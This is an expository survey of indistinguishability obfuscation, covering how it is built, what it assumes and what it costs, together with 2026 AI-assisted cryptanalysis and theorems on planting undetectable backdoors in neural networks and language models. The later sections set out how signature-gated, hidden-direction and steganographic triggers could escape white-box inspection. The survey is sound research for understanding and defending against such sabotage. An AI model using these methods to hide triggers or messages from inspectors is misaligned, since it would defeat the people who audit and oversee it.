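A weaker notion guarantees indistinguishability only for pairs of programs whose equivalence has a short proof. In 2022, Jain and Jin introduced a version for Turing machines that covers pairs whose equivalence is provable in Cook's theory PV, a formal system for reasoning about efficiently computable functions. Their construction handles inputs of unlimited length, but it requires an indistinguishability obfuscator for circuits that is secure against adversaries with far more than polynomial running time.

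*How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for an extremely secure obfuscator. Earlier arguments typically changed an obfuscated program's behaviour one input at a time. With exponentially many inputs, even tiny errors add up, so each step needed extreme security. The new method changes the behaviour on all inputs at once, so ordinary security against polynomial-time adversaries and other standard assumptions are enough. It also works with a variant of iO for which a referee can efficiently check a claimed attack.

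The hidden-trigger argument does not automatically carry over to the proof-based notion. Its first step treats the clean and dead-branch programs as equivalent, which would now require a short proof that the random constant c is not an output of G. No such proof is known for an arbitrary generator, so the saboteur would need a generator that allows one. This is probably not much of an obstacle to obfuscation in general, since Shi, Ma and Dai's *Quasilinear Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs of Equivalence* describes a proof-based notion as sufficient for almost all known applications of iO.

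### Inspectors who refuse unreadable programs

In the hidden-trigger argument, an inspector cannot tell an obfuscated program with a live trigger branch from an obfuscated clean one, but can easily tell either from the clean interlock in readable form. The saboteur's program is therefore hidden only if honest programmers also deliver obfuscated programs and the inspector accepts them.

The theorem therefore does not affect an inspector who rejects unreadable programs. Under the Air Force's rules, reviewers could reject an obfuscated interlock without determining whether it contained a trigger, because its developer could not trace each part of the code to a requirement. The saboteur would have to write code that looks innocent when read, as in the Underhanded C Contest.

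Refusing obfuscated programs has a drawback when honest authors have good reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting a trade secret from customers. But such an author can still satisfy an inspector by confidentially sharing the readable source code and the random choices the obfuscator used. The inspector reruns the obfuscator on that source code with the same choices and checks that the result matches the delivered program bit for bit, much as Air Force reviewers recompile source code.

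A saboteur could not pass off the live-branch program in this way. An obfuscated program computes the same function as its source code, so obfuscating clean source code could not produce a working trigger, whatever random choices the saboteur claimed to have made. Handing over the true source code would expose the extra branch.

Both refusal and confidential disclosure require a readable original. A developer who obfuscates an interlock has one, but a developer who trains a neural network usually does not.

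## Building indistinguishability obfuscation, its assumptions and its cost, 2013 to 2026

The argument for an undetectable trigger depends on an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator (iO). Garg and colleagues published the first candidate in 2013, twelve years after Barak and colleagues announced the definition. Since 2020 cryptographers have been able to derive iO from well-studied assumptions, but the obfuscated programs would run far too slowly to use.

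### The 2013 candidate

Garg and colleagues first rewrote a circuit as a long product of small matrices. At each step, the program reads one input bit to choose between two 5 × 5 matrices, each of which reorders five items. If the circuit outputs 0, the product of the chosen matrices is the identity, which leaves the items in place. If it outputs 1, the product is some other fixed reordering.

An AND of two bits x and y takes four steps, using two reorderings A and B for which AB differs from BA. The steps apply A if x is 1, B if y is 1, the inverse of A if x is 1, and the inverse of B if y is 1. If either bit is 0, the remaining steps cancel out, and if both are 1, the product is ABA⁻¹B⁻¹, which is not the identity. Each further layer of gates multiplies the number of steps by about four, so the method suits only shallow circuits. To handle deeper circuits, Garg and colleagues added homomorphic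 encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. The user runs an encrypted program, and an obfuscated shallow circuit checks that the computation was done correctly and decrypts the answer.

The matrices would reveal the program if anyone could read them, so the obfuscator multiplies neighbouring matrices by random ones that cancel in the full product. A reader could still multiply only part of the sequence, or treat an input bit as 0 at one step and as 1 at a later one. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues stored the entries in a *multilinear map*, an encoding that lets anyone add hidden numbers, multiply them a fixed number of times and test whether the final result is zero, but should allow nothing else.

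### Attacks and repairs

The multilinear maps were the weak point. They hid each number behind random noise, but a successful zero test revealed a little about that noise. Attackers combined many such results into equations and solved them for the hidden values. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2022) describes repeated cycles of attacks and fixes, which reduced confidence in the approach. Most constructions had no security proof from a simple assumption, and others relied on an assumption their designers had invented for the proof.

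Researchers then tried to build obfuscation with fewer multiplications. They showed that maps for products of three hidden numbers would be enough, but the same kind of attack broke the known candidates for such maps. Products of two hidden numbers are much safer, because cryptographers have long used *pairings* on elliptic curves to compute them. A pairing takes encodings of a and b and produces an encoding of ab, which nobody can multiply again. The remaining problem was to build obfuscation using only polynomials of degree 2.

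### Compressing a table of outputs

Publishing the complete table of a program's outputs hides everything about how the program works, but the interlock's table would have 2^128 entries, far too many to write out. An obfuscator whose output is only slightly shorter than the table is enough to build full iO. Its output must have size about 2^(n(1−ε)) for n input bits and some ε > 0, but it may take as long to run as writing out the table. With ε = 0.01, the output for the interlock would be smaller than the table by a factor of only 2.4.

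*Functional encryption* links this weak obfuscator to full iO. Someone with a key for a function F can compute F(x) from an encryption of x, but learns nothing else about x. To obfuscate a circuit C, its author publishes an encryption of C paired with an empty string, along with one key for each input bit. Each key turns an encryption of C and a partial input into two new encryptions, one with a 0 added to the partial input and one with a 1. A user follows the path through this tree that matches their input, and after 128 steps a last key reveals C's answer. The sizes would multiply from level to level and become unmanageable if encrypting took as much work as writing out the function's results, but the weak obfuscator's slight compression prevents this.

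Jain and colleagues describe another simplification, in which the obfuscator replaces each answer C(x) with a *randomized encoding*, a scrambled string that reveals only C(x). Each bit of this string depends on only a few bits of the data used to compute it, so the string is much easier to compute under encryption than C. Each of the 2^n inputs needs its own random bits for the scrambling, but a pseudorandom generator can expand them all from a shorter seed. The table shrinks because the author has to encrypt only C and the seed.

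### The 2020 theorem and its assumptions

This generator has to be very simple, but each output bit must depend on at least five seed bits. Computing it directly takes polynomials of degree higher than 2, which a pairing cannot evaluate.

Jain and colleagues got around this by publishing a copy of the seed masked with secret linear combinations and occasional random errors. Anyone can do high-degree calculations on the public copy, so the pairing only has to handle the secret data. The program's author prepares products of the secret numbers in advance, which keeps this part of the calculation at degree 2. The errors spoil only a few outputs, so the author can add compact corrections.

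The Jain and colleagues theorem of 2020 states that iO exists for all polynomial-size circuits if four assumptions hold:

- *Learning with errors* (LWE). Take many linear equations in secret numbers, modulo a prime, and add a small error to each right-hand side. No efficient procedure can tell the results from random numbers.
- *Learning parity with noise* (LPN) over a large field. Most of the equations are now exactly right, but a small fraction have completely random errors. With ℓ unknowns, this fraction is 1/ℓ^δ for some constant δ between 0 and 1. The results should again look random.
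- A *local* pseudorandom generator exists. It stretches n bits to n^(1+τ) for some τ > 0, although each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits.
- The *SXDH* assumption holds for pairings. In either of the two groups that a pairing combines, someone who sees encodings of a and b cannot tell an encoding of ab from an encoding of a random number.

The same researchers later removed LWE from the list. Their 2022 account uses LPN, a local generator and DLIN, an assumption about pairings that dates from 2004. The study of LPN goes back to work on error-correcting codes in the 1950s. According to *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* (Hsieh, Jain and Lin, 2025), sparse LPN, in which each equation involves only a few unknowns, can replace the local generator.

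### What "subexponential" demands

Each assumption must hold with *subexponential* security, meaning that an efficient attacker's advantage must be below 2^−(n^c) for some constant c > 0, where n is the size of the hard problem. Ordinary security requires only that the advantage be negligible.

The step from functional encryption to iO sets the stricter requirement because its proof handles one input at a time. For the interlock, the proof makes 2^128 changes, and the attacker's advantage at each one must stay well below 2^−128, so n^c must exceed 128. That puts n above 16,384 if c is 1/2, and above 268 million if c is 1/4. Nobody knows the value of c, and the theorem requires only that some positive value works.

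An assumption can be subexponentially secure even if some attacks on it take less than exponential time. The best known attacks on LPN take about 2^(ℓ^(1−δ)) steps, which is less than exponential. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm for certain versions of LWE that takes about 2^(n/ln ln n) steps. For large n, this is fewer than 2^(n/1000) steps but more than 2^(n^0.99), so LWE could still have the security that iO needs. A *quasi-polynomial* attack, such as one taking n^(log n) steps, would contradict subexponential security as cryptographers usually define it, because n^(log n) grows more slowly than 2^(n^c) for every positive c.

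### The search for quantum-resistant versions

A large enough quantum computer could efficiently solve the problem that protects pairings, which would break the 2020 construction and its successors. LWE has no known efficient quantum attack. It belongs to *lattice* cryptography, which relies on problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Many researchers have tried to build iO from lattices alone.

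The lattice proposals that Hsieh and colleagues review encrypt the program homomorphically and let the user compute its whole table of outputs in encrypted form. The obfuscator also supplies a short hint that decrypts the table. The hint must reveal the outputs but not the program, and plain LWE does not guarantee this. Designers therefore assumed that LWE problems stay hard even for someone who has the hint.

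Cryptanalysts have found attacks or counterexamples for all four earlier assumptions that Hsieh and colleagues compare. In two cases, the hints had structure an attacker could exploit. In the other two, opening the table leaked information about the small errors that keep LWE secure. Some of these results break only a specially chosen implementation, but they still remove the reason to trust the general assumption.

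Hsieh and colleagues proposed a replacement in which each hint, taken alone, is just a random matrix with small entries. The hint opens an encryption of zero exactly, so there is no leftover error to leak. They checked the known attack methods and found none that applied. At the same conference, Cini, Lai and Woo (2025), in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*, presented hints that are as random as correct decryption allows. Their proof uses NTRU, an established lattice assumption, and a new one called Equivocal LWE. Both proposals avoid the mistakes that broke earlier ones, but they have had little more than a year of public scrutiny.

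Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) reduced the problem to obfuscating pseudorandom functions. In *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, they proved that an obfuscator for this one class, combined with LWE, would yield iO for every circuit, including against quantum attackers, provided both the obfuscator and LWE have subexponential security. Nobody has yet built such an obfuscator from LWE alone.

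### What it would cost

*Obfuscation* (2026), an essay on Vitalik Buterin's website, puts the running time of the schemes with the best security proofs somewhere above λ^10, where λ is the security parameter, usually 100 or 120. Even without constant factors, 100^10 is 10^20 steps, which would take about 3,000 years at a billion steps a second. The schemes are this slow because they nest several kinds of encryption inside each other and repeat the slowest part for every input bit.

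In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) present a lattice-based scheme that replaces that repeated encryption with matrix products. In the June 2026 revision, they estimate that this makes the step from functional encryption to iO at least 2^118 times faster, so that step accounts for less than 10^−31 percent of the total running time.

By that figure, even if the improved step took a single operation, the whole evaluation would need more than 10^33 operations, which would take over 30 million years on a machine that performs 10^18 a second. Almost all of this time would go into decrypting the functional encryption, which Diamond iO still requires. The scheme depends on a new assumption and on a form of evasive LWE. Hsieh and colleagues found counterexamples to some assumptions in the evasive LWE family. For general circuits, the scheme also needs an idealised model of pseudorandom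 functions.

The essay on Buterin's website compares the state of obfuscation to that of SNARKs, a kind of short cryptographic proof, in 2010. SNARKs became practical as researchers removed successive bottlenecks, and obfuscation might eventually take "only" a day on a powerful graphics processor. For now, a saboteur could not deliver a working interlock protected by provable iO.

### Obfuscation that people can run

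Commercial obfuscation is fast, but it has no comparable security proof. Software companies use it to protect games and other proprietary programs by rearranging the code until it is hard to follow. The WhibOx contests test a demanding version called *white-box cryptography*, in which a program must keep a secret even though the attacker controls the computer it runs on. Jain and colleagues report that contestants submitted 97 obfuscated programs in 2021, and that analysts broke them all before the contest ended.

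An inspector should expect a lower success rate than the contest analysts, who know that each program contains a secret and can check when they have found it. The inspector may be looking for a trigger that does not exist. The contest also attracted many people who wanted to break the entries. Still, the result suggests that a saboteur who needs a program to run today cannot count on ordinary obfuscation to withstand a determined search.

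### If an assumption fails

If P equalled NP, all of these assumptions would be false, and obfuscation could no longer hide a trigger from an inspector. Jain and colleagues cite a proof that iO implies one-way functions if NP problems are hard in a suitable worst-case sense, so iO could not exist in Impagliazzo's Pessiland.

The failure of a single assumption would have a more limited effect. If LWE proved false, the 2020 proof would fail, but the later version without LWE would survive. If the pairing assumption proved false, both proofs would fail, but the lattice proposals would be unaffected. A false assumption would also invalidate only the proof, and someone would still have to turn that failure into an attack on the obfuscator before an inspector could use it.

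Even then the inspector might not find the trigger, because stripping the obfuscation from the locked interlock would expose its extra branch but not the message that opens it. An inspector can also keep a program and examine it again when better attacks appear. Intelligence services do something similar with encrypted messages. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already collecting data to decrypt later.

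### AI-driven cryptanalysis in 2026

AI systems produced several published results in cryptanalysis during 2026. In July, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, after working largely on its own for about 60 hours. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that recovering a key from the smallest test version now took 2^38 operations, down from about 2^64. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme from the US standards process.

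In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to break eight published constructions. In every case the design failed while the underlying assumption remained intact. The same kind of failure is a risk for iO, whose constructions build many components on a few assumptions, leaving plenty of room for design mistakes.

On October 26, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that satisfiability takes exponential time even for 3-CNF formulas. Finding a trigger is a satisfiability problem, so in theory the new algorithm speeds up an inspector's search. It can also attack the local generators in the iO theorem, because each output bit is a condition on a few seed bits. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses,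 which is more than any computer could store.

For *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026), Smart prompted ChatGPT to apply the same mathematics to LWE problems with extra algebraic structure. The resulting attack's exponent is smaller than exhaustive search's by a factor that grows only like the square root of a logarithm. An attack this slow is compatible with the subexponential security that iO requires, and Smart explicitly claims no practical attack.

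The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reports that leading cryptographers were already concerned after OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results in October. In late November, rumours spread that an AI company had broken widely used encryption. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that Anthropic published a much narrower result on November 30. Unreleased Claude models had found a quantum algorithm for problems on *module lattices*, the structured lattices behind two US encryption and signature standards.

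The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers, assessed the work. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack runs in quasi-polynomial time as the structured parts of the lattice grow. Against the smallest standard versions, it would still need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, making it much worse than older attacks. Anthropic found no improved attack on unstructured lattices, and its other results strengthened the case for them.

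For iO, the new attack's quasi-polynomial growth matters more than the enormous amount of computation it requires. A construction that needs subexponential security from the affected lattices could no longer be considered resistant to quantum computers. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) lists NTRU, which Cini and colleagues use, among the problems whose security needs reassessment. Hsieh and colleagues' proposal uses ordinary LWE, so the attack does not directly threaten it, but the evidence in favour of unstructured lattices does not cover the proposal's hints.

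Other findings remain secret. On December 2, the NSA and two other US government agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", though the NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, by the cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026), also sees no immediate danger but warns against dismissing Anthropic's published result.

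Zvi (2026) reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that the official warnings followed private findings by both OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice papers. He rejects the claim that anyone has "cracked" encryption and traces some early rumours to a misreading of Aaronson, who had predicted that the companies were holding back major results. Outsiders cannot tell whether the findings weaken pairings or any other ingredient of iO until the companies publish them.

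## Theorems on undetectable backdoors in neural network weights, 2022 to 2026

An inspector who doubts an obfuscated interlock can ask for its readable source code, but a trained neural network has no equivalent. Training sets its weights, so even an honest developer can't explain why a particular weight has its value. Every weight is like the unexplained constant in the locked interlock's extra branch. It is therefore natural to compare a suspicious network with one that honest training could have produced.

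Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, turned this comparison into a definition and proved theorems about it. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications, but the company may have kept a way to get any application approved by changing a few minor details.

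### Two notions of undetectability

Machine learning researchers had been studying backdoors for several years. They tended to call a backdoor undetectable if existing detectors missed it, but they kept building detectors that caught earlier backdoors, then backdoors that evaded those detectors. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted a guarantee against every efficient detector, including those nobody had invented yet.

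The definition compares two training procedures. The honest one takes data and outputs a classifier h. The dishonest one outputs a classifier h̃ together with a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly change an input to get a different answer from h̃. Both procedures make random choices, so each produces a distribution of classifiers. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to the honest procedure if, for every distribution of data and every efficient test A, |Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| is negligible. The backdoor has *black-box undetectability* if this holds for every efficient test with black-box access to the classifier, and *white-box undetectability* if it also holds for those with white-box access.

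Under either version, a classifier with a backdoor must be about as accurate as one without a backdoor, because otherwise an efficient test could tell them apart by measuring accuracy. Triggers must also be extremely rare in ordinary data.

How easily a backdoor can be hidden depends heavily on the honest training procedure used for comparison. If that procedure involved no random choices, an inspector with the data could rerun it and compare the weights, so white-box undetectability would be impossible. A backdoor is easier to hide when honest networks already contain a lot of unexplained randomness.

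### A backdoor for any model, visible in its architecture

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor. The proof adds a hidden branch that runs only on inputs carrying the saboteur's valid digital signature. On every other input, the altered model gives the same answer as the original. Finding an input on which the two models differ would therefore require forging a signature, which is infeasible even with the full weights.

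The backdoor is also *non-replicable*. Someone who sees many triggered inputs cannot produce a new one, because valid signatures do not help anyone forge another. In the bank's case, a customer who bought one guaranteed approval could not use it to make others to sell.

White-box access changes the result because the model has to contain a signature checker, and an inspector who examines the architecture may well notice a component that ordinary training would not produce. As with the locked interlock, the extra branch is visible even though nobody can open it. Goldwasser and colleagues described a four-layer checker that would look more natural, but they could not prove it undetectable. They also considered obfuscating the model, but judged the guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) too weak to give white-box undetectability in any straightforward way.

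### Random weights with a hidden direction

The white-box theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer of *random features*, a much narrower class of models. The developer picks the hidden layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer, which combines the hidden layer's results.

In the main theorem, each hidden unit multiplies the d input numbers by d random weights, adds the products and a random shift, and takes the cosine of the sum. The d weights of one unit can be pictured as a point in d-dimensional space, so the hidden layer is a cloud of points. Detecting the backdoor then becomes a statistical test between two hypotheses about the cloud:

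- In an honest network, the points follow a standard Gaussian distribution, which gives the same bell curve in every direction.
- In an altered network, the points look Gaussian except along one secret direction, where they bunch into thin, evenly spaced layers.

Cryptographers call the layered distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Along almost any direction other than the secret one, the points appear to follow a bell curve. An inspector with unlimited time could find the secret direction from a moderate number of points. But Bruna, Regev and colleagues proved in 2021 that an efficient test for this kind of hidden layering would also give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately short vectors in arbitrary lattices. Cryptographers believe no such algorithm exists.

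The proof then extends this from the cloud of points to the finished network. Suppose an inspector had an efficient test for networks with this backdoor. Given a cloud of unknown origin, anyone could use it as a hidden layer, train the output layer honestly and apply the test to the resulting network. The outcome would identify the kind of cloud and so solve the lattice problem. The argument holds even if the inspector has the training data and knows that the company followed the prescribed training algorithm exactly, because the two networks differ only in the random numbers used to create them.

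Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar proof for *ReLU* units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The secret direction involves only a few of the inputs, and the weights vary slightly more along it than they would without the backdoor. Detecting such a direction is an instance of a problem called *sparse PCA*, which is hard if the *planted clique* conjecture is true. Suppose a coin toss has decided whether each pair among n people know each other. Somebody may then have picked a group much smaller than √n and introduced all its members to one another. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can tell whether this happened.

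The two theorems depend on different assumptions. The quantum attack on module lattices that Anthropic published in November 2026 does not directly apply to the cosine result, which relies on lattices without module structure, and it has no known bearing on planted cliques.

Both theorems apply only to networks with a single hidden layer whose weights stay random. Goldwasser and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept and noted that developers usually train all of a network's weights, starting from random values. They did not prove that the backdoor would survive this training. The backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees one input before and after it is changed to trigger the backdoor can work out the key.

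### Whether the key is worth having

Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that undetectable backdoors could prevent anyone from efficiently certifying that a classifier is robust to *adversarial examples*, inputs changed slightly to make it give the wrong answer. Most classifiers have these even without a backdoor, and researchers have tried to train classifiers that provably do not. If such a training method existed but had an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest trainer could deliver a classifier in which every input had an adversarial example. No efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one, so any efficient procedure that reliably certified robust classifiers would also certify backdoored ones.

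This argument requires honest classifiers to be robust, which now looks doubtful for the cosine networks. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the key to the cosine backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation.

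Honest cosine networks must be about as vulnerable to the keyless method as altered ones. Anyone can confirm an adversarial example by running the network, so if the method worked noticeably better on altered networks, it would be an efficient test for the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. The theorem remains true, but the hidden weakness is one that honest networks already have.

The signature backdoor does not have this problem, because its owner can do something that anyone else could do only by forging a signature. A harmful white-box backdoor must be undetectable to inspectors, and its key must give the owner an ability that others lack.

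### Networks that honest developers obfuscate

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, achieved both with iO by changing what the backdoored network is compared with. They compared it with the output of an "honest obfuscated pipeline", in which an honest developer trains a network by any method, converts it into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit with iO and converts the result back into a network. The conversions round some numbers, so the final network matches the trained one only approximately. A developer might obfuscate a network this way to protect trade secrets, or to stop people from recovering private training data from the weights.

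Kalavasis and colleagues proved that if iO and one-way functions exist, every pipeline of this kind has a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. The proof uses the same approach as the hidden-trigger argument for the interlock, and a signature check makes the backdoor non-replicable. They thought a comparable white-box theorem was unlikely to hold for arbitrary training procedures.

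Kalavasis and colleagues recount that Moitra, Mossel and Sandon had already shown in 2021 how to use obfuscation to make a model that fits its training data perfectly and gets everything else wrong, but that nobody can efficiently distinguish from a model that generalises well. A customer with fresh test data would soon notice those errors, whereas the 2024 backdoor changes too few answers for such data to expose it.

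The main limitation is that even the honest networks contain obfuscated circuits. No developer releases networks like that, and provable iO requires so much computation that nobody could run one. An inspector who received such a network could also refuse it, as they could any obfuscated program. The theorem does not apply to someone inspecting the direct output of a training procedure.

Kalavasis and colleagues extended the idea to language models. Text has no unimportant digits in which to place a trigger, so they assumed the existence of a *steganographic function*, which hides one message inside another that reads normally. They described all their constructions as purely theoretical and left open whether something weaker than iO would be enough.

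### Deep networks and inspectors with unlimited time

Bogdanov and colleagues avoid obfuscation altogether. Their theorem, from July 2026, covers networks with any number of layers and limits what even an inspector with unlimited computing power can detect. The network must satisfy three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies n input numbers by a matrix of random Gaussian weights and outputs only m numbers, where m is much smaller than n. Training never changes this layer.
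- The later layers cannot stretch or shrink the difference between two inputs by more than a limited factor. Mathematicians call such a function *bi-Lipschitz*.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Each constraint has some precedent in practice. Developers can use a random compressing layer to shrink their data because it approximately preserves the distances between inputs, a result that goes back to Johnson and Lindenstrauss in 1984. Some developers also limit stretching to make networks more robust.

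The secret in this case is a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1, that the first layer maps almost to zero. Adding the list to any input changes all n of the input's numbers but leaves the network's output almost the same, whereas in the loan example a tiny change to the input flips the answer. A system that compares images by their network outputs might then match two images that should count as different.

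The secret determines how the second input differs from the first, which limits the owner's control. The theorem does not give the owner a way to make two arbitrary images match, or to force a chosen output as a trigger makes the interlock output "release". Bogdanov and colleagues list stronger forms of control as an open question.

The paper defines a backdoor's *strength* as the smallest difference in outputs that any efficient method can find between two distinct inputs without the secret, divided by the largest difference that the owner ever gets using the secret. The secret is useful if the strength is above 1. The theorem guarantees a strength of at least roughly 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)), where β measures how much the later layers distort distances.

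The strength is therefore exponential in n/m, the factor by which the first layer compresses its input. With n = 1,000,000 inputs and m = 1,000, 2^(n/m) is about 10^301, while √(nm) is only about 32,000. Distortion lowers the strength, but ten later layers of leaky ReLUs, a common type of unit, at their default setting would reduce it by a factor of only about 10^20 if their weight matrices caused no distortion. These figures assume that the network stores its weights to as many digits as the proof requires. Networks in use store far fewer digits, so the figures do not apply to them directly.

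### How close the altered weights are to honest ones

Bogdanov and colleagues measure undetectability by *total variation distance*. This is the largest difference, over all tests, however slow, between how often a test flags altered networks and how often it flags honest ones. They prove that the distance is at most √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. With n = 1,000,000 inputs and m = 1,000, √(m/n) is about 0.03.

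The distance is small because honest matrices also have secrets of this kind. When n is much larger than m, a random matrix almost certainly maps some lists of +1s and −1s nearly to zero, although nobody can feasibly find them. Let N be the number of such lists for a given matrix. The altered distribution weights each matrix in proportion to N, so the two distributions would be identical if N were the same for every matrix. N varies a little, but Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the average of N² exceeds the square of the average of N by a factor of only 1 + O((m/n) log(n/m)), plus a term that shrinks exponentially with m. The bound on the distance follows from this by a standard inequality.

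Only the saboteur's version of the interlock has a trigger. Here, by contrast, honest and altered networks both contain pairs of distant inputs with nearly equal outputs, and the main difference is that the dishonest trainer knows how to produce them. An inspector with unlimited time could find such a pair by exhaustive search, but that would not show that the trainer had done anything wrong.

The undetectability does not depend on any unproved assumption, but the owner's advantage requires certain lattice problems to be hard in the worst case. If P equalled NP, altered networks would still be just as close to unaltered ones, but anyone could find a secret, so the owner would have no advantage.

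Bogdanov and colleagues use a weaker standard than is usual in cryptography. They call a backdoor statistically undetectable if the distance tends to zero as the network grows, whereas cryptographers normally require the distance to be negligible. They also prove that an efficient test achieves an advantage of order √(m/n), so their bound is nearly the best possible. The test sums the squares of all the first-layer weights, because this sum tends to be slightly smaller in an altered network than in an unaltered one.

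In the example with a million inputs, the total should be about a billion. It varies by about 45,000 from one honest network to another, and the backdoor lowers it by about 1,000, so an inspector can learn almost nothing from the total for a single network. An inspector with many thousands of independently altered networks from the same supplier could average out the variation and detect the decrease.

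A trainer can also use the secret legitimately, by revealing it later to prove that they trained the network, because nobody else could have produced the secret.

### What the experiments add

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small network that satisfies the constraints and trained it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, from which a simple classifier can identify the type of clothing with about 89% accuracy. Linear models reach at most about 84%. In their example, the network's outputs for a picture of an ankle boot and an altered version of it are much closer together than its outputs for two different boots.

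The experiment shows that networks of this kind can learn something useful, but it does not test the theorem. The first layer reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so √(m/n) is about 0.57, which would allow a fairly successful test for the backdoor. The guaranteed strength is also poor, since 2^(n/m) is only about 8 and √(nm) is about 448. Bogdanov and colleagues left a precise calculation for networks of practical size to future work.

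They also ran several search methods on single first layers with 100 inputs. Three of the methods produced outputs more than 100 million times larger than those the secret gave. This advantage is far greater than the theorem promises for such small matrices, because they chose secrets too strong for the statistical guarantee to hold. Efficient tests might still be unable to detect backdoors of this strength, but nobody has proved this.

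### What the theorems cover

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the hidden-direction idea to ordinary pretrained image classifiers. It proves white-box undetectability relative to a copy of the classifier with random noise added to its weights, but not relative to the original weights.

| Theorem | Model class | Assumption | Inspector's access | Guarantee |
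|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | One-way functions exist | Black-box | No efficient test detects the backdoor, and it is non-replicable |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine features | One hidden layer of random weights | Worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers | White-box | No efficient test detects the backdoor, but the key gives no real advantage |
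| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU features | One hidden layer of random weights | Planted clique conjecture | White-box | No efficient test detects the backdoor |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network that honest developers would also obfuscate | iO and one-way functions exist | White-box | No efficient test detects the backdoor, and it is non-replicable |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet the three constraints | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the owner's advantage | White-box | No test of any kind has an advantage above about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors |
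| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers with added noise | Sparse PCA is hard | White-box | The advantage of any efficient test tends to zero, relative to the noisy copy |

None of these theorems shows that a backdoor can be white-box undetectable in an ordinary network, where training has adjusted all the weights and the developer releases them unchanged. Today's large language models are of this kind. Even a standard image classifier violates the constraints that Bogdanov and colleagues impose, because its later layers have to compress the data again to reach a short list of classes.

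The obstacle is partly mathematical. White-box undetectability compares altered weights with honest ones, so a proof needs an exact description of the honest weights. That description takes one line for a random layer, but nobody has one for trained weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* when explaining why they could not fully prove that their backdoor is white-box undetectable.

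The missing proof does not help an inspector much, since nobody has proved that backdoors in ordinary trained networks can always be found either. The theorems also cover only backdoors that somebody planted and holds the key to, not hidden functionality that a network develops in training without anyone intending it.

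## When a defender can win without reading the model, 2024 to 2026

The theorems on undetectable backdoors are about an inspector who receives a model and has to decide whether it contains a backdoor, but a user may not need to know this. The bank in the loan example could tolerate a classifier it doesn't trust if it could flag each triggered application on arrival, or replace the classifier's answers with safe ones. It could also dictate how the company trains the classifier, or demand a proof along with it.

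### A game about a single input

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study the first option as a game. The game uses a small number ε and a class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and a function f from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
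3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a second function f* from the class. It must disagree with f on x*, but may disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender has to accept the first pair and reject the second.

The defender sees the function's full description and the input, and can draw random examples from D labelled by the function they received. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. A class is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with 1/2 for random guessing.

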